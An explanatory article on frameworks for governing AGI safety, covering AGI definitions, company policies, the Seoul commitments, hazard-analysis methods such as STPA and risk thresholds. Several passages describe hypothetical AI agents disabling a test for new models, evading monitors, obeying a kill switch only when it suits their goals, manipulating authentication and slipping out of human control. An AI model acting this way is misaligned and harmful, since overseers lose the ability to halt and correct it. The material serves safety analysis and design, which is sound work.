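# Frameworks for Designing and Governing Safe Artificial General Intelligence

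## What a safety framework for AGI is, and who has to use it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A safety framework for AGI is a document or set of rules that sets out how to find the risks of such systems, how much risk to accept, which safeguards to require, who decides, and who checks. Engineers write these frameworks for their own design work, companies write them for their models, legislatures write them for companies, and governments write them for one another.

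### What counts as AGI

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The term still has no generally accepted definition.

A loose definition comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experts, defines AGI as AI that does at least as well as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this is vague, since it doesn't specify which tasks or which humans count. They also quote the charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform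 humans at most economically valuable work".

The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, defines AGI more strictly. Its *International Governance Issues of the Transition* (2023) requires an AGI to be able to learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new and complex problems, with strategies about as good as a person's or better. It classifies a system that has gone further, and pursues its own purposes outside human understanding or control, as artificial superintelligence.

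Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) compares a system's performance on each task with that of adults who have the relevant skill, and considers how wide a range of tasks the system can do to that standard. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may well be an expert at some of them. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI fits most older definitions of AGI, while OpenAI's economic test is closer to Exceptional. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They rate autonomy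 on a separate scale, from zero (a person does everything) to five (the AI is fully autonomous), because people can choose to give a very capable system little autonomy.

These details determine which systems a framework covers. Suppose a model matches the median professional at most desk work, but answers only when asked and cannot alter its own code. It is AGI under GovAI's definition, and a Competent AGI with little autonomy on the DeepMind grid. It is not AGI under the Millennium Project's definition, so a treaty using that definition would not cover it, even though a would-be bioterrorist could consult it.

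The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring systems against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the earlier levels scheme used only skilled adults. Few people in such a sample could debug a program or draft a contract, so a model will pass the sample's median on those tasks long before it passes the median programmer or lawyer. All of these definitions also leave out narrow systems. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. A comparable tool for designing toxins would fall outside any framework written only for AGI.

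Companies have largely avoided having to define "human level" by not using the term AGI. Sixteen of them made joint promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy from the policy archive AGORA), applies to "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the field advances. Read literally, the definition excludes a model once better ones appear, even if it still has dangerous abilities.

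By late 2026 the leading models work as agents that plan and act with little supervision. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. It is hard to tell whether any of them is a Competent AGI, because some of the necessary tests are missing. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed profiling systems on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition. They found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Developers have to choose their safeguards before anyone can fill those gaps.

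### Four things called frameworks

The word "framework" is also ambiguous, and the four things it can mean here differ in whom they bind.

A design method is a procedure that engineers follow to find hazards and place safeguards. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues applied two methods from human factors research, the study of how people and technology work together, to an imagined combat drone controlled by an AGI. They identified five categories of risk, including risks from the drone's goals and risks from too much control. Engineers are not required to use a method like this, and they may use it badly or never hear of it.

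A company policy binds the company that wrote it until the company changes it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and set containment and deployment measures for each level. *Published company policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists nine versions of the policy up to 2026, including four dated between February and May of that year.

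Laws and standards come from outside the company. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A standard such as ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, applies only where an organisation adopts it or a law or contract requires it.

An international scheme is an arrangement between states. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop, but did not yet set, shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Millennium Project asked its experts what enforcement powers a United Nations convention on AGI would need.

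### Three kinds of control, and whose job each one is

A framework of any of these types has to include controls. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, groups them by where they apply. The first group applies to the people who design and build AGI, to make sure that they build it safely. The second is inside the AGI and includes "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules. The third is in the wider system where the AGI operates and includes regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure.

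Paul Salmon, Peter Hancock and Tony Carden had already argued for the same division in The Conversation's *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2019). One of their examples is an AGI tasked with preventing HIV that decides to kill everybody who carries the virus. The system does what its designers asked, so something outside it needs to be able to intervene. They suggest looking for missing controls by modelling the existing ones and how an AGI would probably behave under them, identifying where it could do harm, designing new controls for those points, and running the model again. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (2021), Salmon, Carden and Hancock considered how fifteen categories of human factors methods could apply to a fictional AGI. They concluded that every category could contribute, though some methods would need extending first.

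Designers are responsible for the controls inside the system. They must first write down what the system is for, which tasks it will perform and where, because most risk assessment methods depend on this information. They then build in the limits and test them in situations that the rules do not cover. They also decide, with the organisations that deploy the system, how much it may do without being asked. Morris and colleagues stress that greater capability "unlocks" a higher level of autonomy without requiring it, so a team may use an expert-level system only as a consultant.

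Companies are in the awkward position of having to control themselves. The GovAI survey is still a useful list of what this might involve. In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 51 replied. About 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict how customers use a model, and carry out red teaming (deliberately attacking their own model to find its weaknesses). Company staff gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than academics (1.16). Support was weakest for notifying other laboratories (0.4), and 16.2% of respondents disagreed that developers should avoid sudden jumps in capability. These figures show what experts found reasonable in principle, as respondents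 did not have to choose between a practice and a launch date.

A company that deploys somebody else's model is responsible for a smaller share of the work, mostly monitoring, setting operating procedures, and making sure staff know when to step in.

Regulators provide the check that a company cannot perform on itself. To do this, they need a definition of who the rules cover, access to evidence about the models, and the power to order changes. Governments have to give them that power by law. Governments also have to deal with each other, because national rules apply only within one country and developers are in more than one. The Seoul text also gives a developer's home government a role in advising on thresholds and receiving information that the company does not publish.

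### What the research on AGI risk could support

When the UniSC group began its work, there was little research on what these controls should guard against. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), a review written mostly by researchers at the same university, found only 16 relevant articles. The review followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting reviews so that others can repeat them. On 26 August 2020, the reviewers searched three databases for peer-reviewed journal articles in English on the risks of AI at or above human level, and found 136 records, including 39 duplicates. They excluded 80 of the remaining 97 based on their titles and abstracts, and six more after reading them in full. They then added five articles from the bibliographies of the 11 that were left.

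Eight of the sixteen were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, such as fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes), two examined existing standards or law, and one was a survey of public perceptions. Thirteen gave no description of what their AGI would actually do. McLean and colleagues grouped the risks under six headings:

- AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers, including failures of confinement during development;
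- AGI receiving unsafe goals, or developing them as it improves itself;
- development of unsafe AGI, above all through a race to be first;
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values, or with no capacity for moral judgement;
- inadequate management of AGI, meaning that existing risk management and legal processes are not up to the task;
- existential risks, to humanity as a whole.

A literature of this size can support a checklist, which an analyst can use to see whether the team has overlooked a heading. The MIT AI Risk Repository (2024), a catalogue of such lists, includes the six headings for reference. The literature cannot establish how likely any of these outcomes is, or that a particular control works, because there was no AGI to observe and half of the articles argued from existing theories and concepts. The headings also overlap. The same accident could belong under both "existential",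 which describes how bad an outcome is, and "inadequate management", which describes why it might happen.

The literature looks thin partly because of how McLean and colleagues searched it. They left out conference papers, preprints and books, although they acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish at conferences. Their cut-off date was also more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

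Three of the sixteen articles deal directly with frameworks. McLean and colleagues report that Bradley (2020) examined ISO 31000 and found that an organisation applying it to AGI would remain exposed to risks nobody had anticipated. Nindler (2019) judged the United Nations' legal and institutional capacity too weak to manage existential threats from AI. Only Barrett and Baum (2017) combined safe goals inside the system, confinement around it and review boards in society in one model. The other modelling studies mostly examined these safeguards one at a time, so they could not show whether a failure in one place would defeat the safeguards in another.

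### From Seoul to statute

The companies had similar doubts about ordinary risk management. Many developers already had policies for a broad range of risks, but the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, explains that its members wrote separate frameworks for some extreme risks because conventional approaches may be inadequate for them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had recommended much the same under the name "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer thoroughly assesses the risks of its models, then sets thresholds and commits to specific measures in advance.

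The Seoul commitments turned this advice into a promise with a deadline. The UK government (2024) published them on 21 May 2024 and had added further signatories by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and describe how its safeguards would keep the risk below them. If no safeguard could do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. This last promise is strong as written, but the commitments are voluntary, and the company sets its own thresholds (with "input from trusted actors") and assesses whether the risk left after safeguards stays below them. It may also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to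 a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

Most of the best-known developers published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve companies that published one after the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices.

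In 2023, Schuett and colleagues outlined how such practices become law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write the standards into statute. They added that these steps often run in parallel. In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) was still making recommendations for future risk management standards for frontier AI. By then California had passed SB 53, and the European Union had a Code of Practice that calls for signatories to write their own frameworks. Legislators had thus begun to rely on company frameworks before there was a settled standard for what one should contain. Where a law requires a developer to follow the framework it has written, the developer decides how strict that duty is, subject to any minimum the law sets.

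## Finding how an AGI system could cause harm

A safety team cannot work out where to put safeguards from a list of known dangers alone, such as the six headings of the 2021 review or the much longer MIT repository. The team needs to know who could lose control of what, and which late decision or missing message could cause it. Lists also include only dangers that people have already thought of, usually while considering a different system.

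Lists also encourage the reader to look for a faulty part, even though harm can come from parts that all work as intended but interact badly. For example, an alarm may sound on time while the only person authorized to respond is on a flight. Hazard analysis therefore starts with a description of a particular system, including its people and procedures, which the analyst searches piece by piece.

### Imagined systems with missing parts

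Human factors researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast and colleagues elsewhere have applied two methods of this kind to hypothetical AGI systems. In both, analysts diagram the system, then remove parts of the diagram to see what would go wrong.

Work Domain Analysis produces a hierarchy with the system's purposes at the top, followed by the values by which people judge it, its functions, and its physical objects. Lines connect each item to the items it supports and those that support it. Analysts build the hierarchy from documents and expert knowledge. In the Broken Nodes version, the analyst supposes that one item fails or works badly, follows the lines to see what else is affected, and repeats this for every item. This produces a list of risks, each tied to a place in the hierarchy.

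Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) uses three networks, one each for the tasks, the agents (people, organisations and machines) and the information they need. Analysts combine the networks to show what information must pass along each link between two tasks or two agents. In the Broken Links version, they delete one piece of information from one link and record the consequence.

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) applied Broken Links to MILTON, an imaginary AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. The government owns MILTON, which controls autonomous vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems. Its goals are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and good economic performance. In three online workshops, the researchers worked out what MILTON would do, and six of them drew the networks over two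 days. The networks included five main tasks, 33 agents, ranging from cyclists and police to phone apps, and 41 kinds of information. One analyst broke the links, a second checked the results, and the rest of the team reviewed them.

This analysis identified 363 risks. Many are mundane. For example, if MILTON does not pass on traffic information, drivers end up in jams. About half of the risks concern road safety. Twenty-one involve MILTON removing itself from human control. In one of these, MILTON's controllers receive no information about its plans, so they cannot check them against what they have approved. Another 73 would damage public relations, a danger that McLean and colleagues had not seen in earlier research on AGI. If people hear nothing about MILTON's performance, they may stop trusting it and press for its removal. The networks also indicated that MILTON would have no direct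 connection to pedestrians and cyclists, so it would have to reach them through apps and social media, which it could also use to manipulate them.

The total of 363 does not measure how dangerous MILTON would be, because splitting "traffic status" into two items would have raised the total. The method also directs attention to missing information, and the team left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, as well as links that did not involve MILTON.

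In the combat drone study, Salmon and colleagues used Broken Nodes and Broken Links together. They grouped the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. They thought that the armed forces' existing design processes could handle most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or superintelligence. Salmon's *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* reports the Broken Nodes stage separately. The most critical risks in that stage came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or that became too intelligent for people to manage. A hierarchy that shows values beside purposes is well suited to exposing the first of these risks.

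Over-control and enfeeblement can occur without any malfunction. Enfeeblement usually means that people lose skills because they rely on a machine. For example, an air force that relied on a drone to fly every mission could end up with nobody able to plan one, even if the drone flew perfectly.

It is less clear that anyone building AGI has used this work. In *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues (2023) collected the views of ten researchers on what the discipline of human factors could contribute. They wanted the discipline to work with AGI developers and take part in every stage of a system's life, but saw little evidence that it was influencing development programmes.

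### An order to halt that comes too late

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is more established in industry, and standards for aircraft and road vehicles refer to it. It is based on an accident theory by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control rather than of broken parts.

Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller, such as a person, team or program, sends commands through an actuator to the process it is supposed to control, and a sensor sends back feedback. The controller has a "process model", which is its beliefs about what the process is doing, and a set of rules for choosing the next command. A thermostat's process model is simply that the room is as warm as the thermometer reads. If somebody moves the thermometer into the sun, the heating stays off in a cold house even though nothing has broken.

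The analysis has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, work out when each command would be unsafe, and write "loss scenarios" that explain how this could happen.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and others, whose staff use an AI agent for coding and research. One of the losses it considers is people losing control over the company's code and infrastructure. The hazard it examines is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. The corresponding constraint is that the safeguards must always match the model's capabilities, and if they stop matching, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

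The company's safety and security team is at the top of the diagram, with the software engineers, the agent and the codebase below it. Commands go down and feedback comes up. One of the safety team's commands is to kill a running copy of the agent. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, and the halt order could go wrong in each of these ways:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the halt order |
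|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command when it is needed | The agent is weakening a security check and nobody halts it |
| The controller gives the command when it causes harm | The team halts the agent halfway through a repair and leaves a system exposed |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order arrives after the agent has done the damage |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The team restarts the agent before finding out what went wrong |

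Carlucci and colleagues focus on an order to stop the agent that comes too late, and describe two ways this could happen. The team may recognise the need to stop the agent but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or the warning may be stuck in a queue.

In the imaginary company, some agents work for hours or a whole day, software reviews their sessions after they end, and a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes later. Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour job at midnight and disables a test for new models at one o'clock, and the filters meant to block risky actions don't stop it. The monitoring software gets the record at eight. At half past, a reviewer reads it and asks a manager for permission to kill the agent, which has already finished. A colleague may have merged its code by then. Although everyone has followed the procedure, killing the agent would no longer undo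 anything.

An analyst can turn this scenario into design requirements, such as a maximum time between a dangerous action and a halt, someone on duty who can order the halt alone, and a rule against merging before the monitor has reported. They are the useful output of STPA because engineers can implement them and auditors can check them.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, STECA, to read the published safety frameworks as if they were early design documents. In these documents, they found someone who could approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could pause or restrict its use. The companies may well have someone with that authority. If not, the wait for permission in the example could be much longer.

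Their other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary work can weaken control. For example, exceptions to the permission rules build up, while the same number of reviewers check more and more code. A new model arrives overnight, but the monitors are still set up for the old one. A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code, and so checks whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. STPA can miss such changes if the analyst diagrams only how managers intended the company to work.

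The halt order raises a harder problem if the agent's goals conflict with stopping. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) includes a table of prompts that link features of AI to faults in the control loop. One entry for the kill switch describes an AI that has goals its designers did not intend and obeys only when obeying does not interfere with those goals. Its operators believe it shares their goals, so they may not use the switch, or may let the agent resume too early. In other scenarios, the operators know they should act but depend too heavily on the system to turn it off, or the AI manipulates the authentication mechanism to treat its controller as an imposter.

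Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb plots in chat messages. In one scenario, the officers who check samples of the agent's work miscalculate its error rate and leave the faulty agent running. They found the table straightforward to use, although they had designed both the table and the case. The table covers only a simple loop with a human controller and a system already in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, AI that modifies itself and AI that acts as a controller. The company in the later study has an AI monitor and some agents that share code with one another, so the table covers only part of it.

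### From a capability to a probability of harm

STPA does not give probabilities, so a company that wants to compare two dangers, or find out whether a safeguard is worth its cost, needs a risk model. A risk model traces the steps from something an AI can do to a harm and gives each step a probability. American regulators first built such a model on a large scale in 1975, for nuclear reactors, by combining the estimated failure rates of many components.

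Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and compare two leading ways to do this for AI. In the first, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues developed, modellers choose a scenario such as a type of cyberattack and break it into steps. Past incidents supply a baseline without AI. Experts then estimate how much the AI would change each number, using its scores on tests of dangerous capability as key risk indicators (measurable proxies for risk). In simplified form, the calculation is:

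expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose that 100 groups each make two attempts a year, and that an attempt has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier steps succeeded. An attempt then succeeds 6.25% of the time, giving an expected 12.5 successful attacks a year. If an AI model raises the chance at each step to 60%, an attempt succeeds about 13% of the time and the expected number of successful attacks rises to 26, so modest help at every step roughly doubles the harm. The experts are unsure of their numbers, so they give ranges, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The results show the range of expected annual damage and the steps where a safeguard would help most.

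The other approach is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how the probability of one thing depends on others. It can include defenders as well as attackers, and it gives the probability that a threat crosses a chosen threshold. But the arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders continually responding to each other. It also needs many estimates. For example, a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

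Many of the workshop's problems concerned the evidence and expert judgment used to estimate risk. Scores on capability tests show that a model can do a task, but not how often criminals will try to use that capability or whether they will succeed against a real target. Incident reports rarely record whether the attackers used AI. Few experts know both AI and the relevant danger well. Some researchers use language models in place of experts, but a model's estimates reflect its training data, and it may be estimating the dangers of systems very similar to itself.

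Most risk models also treat the uncertain numbers as independent, but an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. In the example above, suppose the modellers think that each step's chance of success is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. If these uncertainties are independent, the average chance of completing all four steps is still 6.25%. If the AI's general ability determines them all, so that every step is at 30% or every step is at 70%, the average is 12.4%. The risk is about twice as high, although the estimates for the individual steps are the same. Modelling these connections is laborious because five uncertain numbers form 10 pairs, and ten numbers form 45.

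Modellers cannot cover every scenario, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many current risk estimates may be lower bounds. This matters little when a company is deciding which of two safeguards to fund, but it is a serious flaw when the company has to show that total risk is below a limit. Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help, because each additional step needs another poorly supported number.

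Risk modelling is weakest for loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues rejected using it for this risk because there is no established way to divide such an event into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. Cyberattacks are easier to model because there is an established catalogue of attackers' methods and there are real attacks to count. For now, it makes sense to use risk models mainly for misuse, and STPA for loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice nevertheless requires its signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them.

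### Checking the results

MILTON did not exist, so the traffic study could not be checked against a real system. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside their team validated their networks or the risks they identified. In their defence, they say that the team included the developers of EAST and had long experience of road safety research, and that no experts on AGI traffic managers existed. The team's expertise is a good reason to believe that they applied the method correctly, but it does not show that the risks are real or that another team would have found the same ones.

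The methods can at least be tested on ordinary work, but the results are not encouraging. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) measured whether the same analyst got the same results twice with STPA, EAST-Broken Links and a related method, Net-HARMS, and how well the results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. STPA also did best there, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most skilled.

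*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individuals who used Net-HARMS performed poorly against an expert analysis, but that pooling their answers improved the match significantly. A company should therefore have several people analyse its system separately before they compare results. In the traffic study, by contrast, one person identified the risks and the others reviewed them, and reviewers can easily overlook what is missing from a list.

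Even a perfect score in these tests would only show agreement with experts, who may share the same blind spots. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon lists a lack of evidence on reliability and validity among the discipline's long-standing problems, along with a shortage of methods that can predict behaviour.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw different loops and find different hazards, but argue that the method puts these judgements on paper, where others can challenge them. Their study is also easier to test than the one on MILTON, because AI companies already run agents like the ones it describes. A company could measure how long it takes to act on an alert, how many exceptions to its permission rules it has granted, and how well its reviewers check a sample of code. These measurements would show whether the late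 halt order and the gradual weakening of controls are happening. Both remain hypotheses drawn from public documents, and the developers hold the data needed to test them.

Risk models of catastrophes are meant to help prevent them, so researchers can't wait for the outcome to test a model. Workshop participants suggested testing parts of the model instead. Researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much it improves their performance on a set task, and compare the improvement with the risk model's estimate. They can also vary the uncertain inputs to see which ones change the answer, or build several risk models with different assumptions. If the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, a company has some reason to choose it, even if the models' estimates of the damage differ widely. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same experts and capability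 tests.

### Engineering methods and trained models

The kind of analysis used for reactors requires the analyst to identify most of the possible failures in advance. A serious objection to using it for language models is that developers train them on examples and feedback, and nobody writes down how they will behave in every situation. This makes it harder to say what counts as a fault than it is for a boiler, which has a specification.

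Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA is less vulnerable because engineers developed it for systems that include people, such as pilots and plant managers. Like an AI, people are "grown" rather than built, nobody specified their behaviour, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and they sometimes deceive. The method has even covered a chief executive who has to control an organisation of thousands of people who together know far more than any one person. Barrett and colleagues concede that the analogy is imperfect, since an AI may be much faster than a person and may be able to deceive on a different scale.

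The reply works for the outer loops, because an analyst can discover that a warning takes eight hours to reach anyone without predicting the agent's behaviour. It works less well where the safeguard depends on how the agent responds. Unlike a chemical reaction, an agent that knows about the monitor can change its behaviour to avoid it. An STPA diagram can represent this as a false process model or misleading feedback, but the analyst still has to think of the evasion. FRAM is more limited, because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. It also normally treats technology as steady, an assumption that Carlucci and colleagues had to drop for an AI agent.

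Some researchers think that a sufficiently intelligent system would be uncontrollable however its operators arranged the control loops. Barrett and colleagues answer that the analysis would still be worth doing if it led designers to recognise this and not build the system. But a diagram can also make an uncontrollable system look manageable, especially if it includes a kill switch that nobody has tested against an agent trying to avoid it. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach can cover very advanced AI.

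### Risks that nobody has thought of

A systematic search can reveal dangers missing from the usual lists, such as the public relations risks in the traffic study. But Barrett and colleagues say that no method of hazard analysis, including STPA, guarantees a complete result. If the diagram leaves out a danger, the analysis will miss it, however careful the analyst is.

One partial remedy is to vary the starting point. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others in which analysts start with the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its tools and permissions allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than with familiar scenarios. They trace each of these forward to possible harms, and also work backwards from the harms to whatever would make them possible. They consider incompetence as well as competence, since a system can cause damage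 by doing a job badly when people rely on it. Someone who began with a list of cyberattacks would be unlikely to consider that kind of harm.

The other remedy is to repeat the analysis. Every analysis depends on assumptions about what the model can do, who has access to it and how well the defences work, and a new model can suddenly make those assumptions wrong. The workshop's participants suggested recording each assumption with the evidence for it, so that people can see which parts of the analysis a new finding undermines. They did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought that a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result should trigger a review, even if the next one is not yet due.

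## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A company can finish its hazard analysis and still not know whether to release the model. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and turn that decision into something staff can measure.

The limit they choose is the risk tolerance, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. For example, it might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills a thousand people. Nobody can measure such a chance directly, so the company needs proxies. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a virology test. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of forbidden requests that get past the filters in testing.

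*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* connects KRIs and KCIs with an if-then rule from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others. If a KRI reaches its threshold, the matching KCI must reach its own. If the company cannot meet the KCI threshold, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can. To justify each pair of thresholds, the company needs a risk model showing that an AI system with that level of capability and those safeguards leaves a residual risk below the tolerance. The thresholds also need a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

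### From a tolerance to a target for safeguards

As an illustration, suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an attack succeeds because of its model. Its analysts expect 20 serious attempts at misuse a year. Each attempt would have a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.5% chance with it.

added risk per year = 20 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.08

That is one extra successful attack every twelve or thirteen years, or 800 times the tolerance. The safeguards therefore have to stop all but 0.0001 ÷ 0.08 = 0.125% of the added risk. If all attempts are equally dangerous, the KCI threshold is one safeguard failure per 800 attempts, or one every 40 years at 20 attempts a year.

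The same arithmetic gives the KRI threshold. Without safeguards, the model would use up the whole tolerance by raising each attempt's chance of success by just 0.0005 percentage points. No test could detect so small an increase, so this company would need its safeguards in place at the first sign that the model helps attackers.

The tolerance in the example covers only the risk that the model adds. Even without the model, twenty attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would produce an average of 0.02 successful attacks a year. That is 200 times the company's limit, and the company cannot prevent those attacks by changing its model.

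Now suppose that the analysts' estimate of the uplift, meaning the model's help to attackers, is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

| True rise in each attempt's chance of success | Added risk per year without safeguards | Share the safeguards may let through | Risk left if they let through 0.125% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 percentage points | 0.008 | 1.25% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.4 points (the estimate) | 0.08 | 0.125% | 1 in 10,000 |
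| 4 points | 0.8 | 0.0125% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the true rise is 4 points, the company meets its KCI threshold and still runs ten times the risk it meant to accept. It won't see the error in its monitoring data, because its measurements of the filters are correct. If the true rise is 0.04 points, the target was ten times stricter than necessary, and the company turned away legitimate users to reach it.

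Errors of this size are hard to rule out. Researchers would need about 3,000 people in each of two groups, all attempting the attack, to have a good chance of telling a 0.1% success rate from a 0.5% one. They instead study substitutes for real attacks, usually written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people with a little scientific training and asked them to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group had only ordinary internet search, another had an AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group it came from.

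The model gave expert-level instructions across the domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. A KRI of "gives expert-level instructions" would therefore have required a company to act in more domains than a KRI of "improves a novice's plan". Both indicators cover only written instructions and plans, since nobody tried to build anything. An earlier RAND Corporation trial, which Gupta and colleagues review, compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant difference between those with and without a language model. A trial of that size could detect only a large effect.

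### What four companies have written down

The table condenses the thresholds of four large developers, with the date of each version. Anthropic has revised its policy since February 2026.

| Company | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Equals a capable mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher |
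| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress five times faster than in 2024, for several months |
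| Anthropic (February 2026) | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with its historical rate |
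| Meta (February 2025) | Automates a complete break-in to a well-protected corporate network | Puts known weapons within reach of people with low or moderate skill | None |

The four companies' thresholds are most alike for biological weapons, because all four worry about people who could not make a weapon without help. Their thresholds for cyberattacks differ more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier Anthropic policy described a dangerous level of hacking ability but left the exact threshold for later, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test for the ability but did not commit to any particular safeguard if a model had it.

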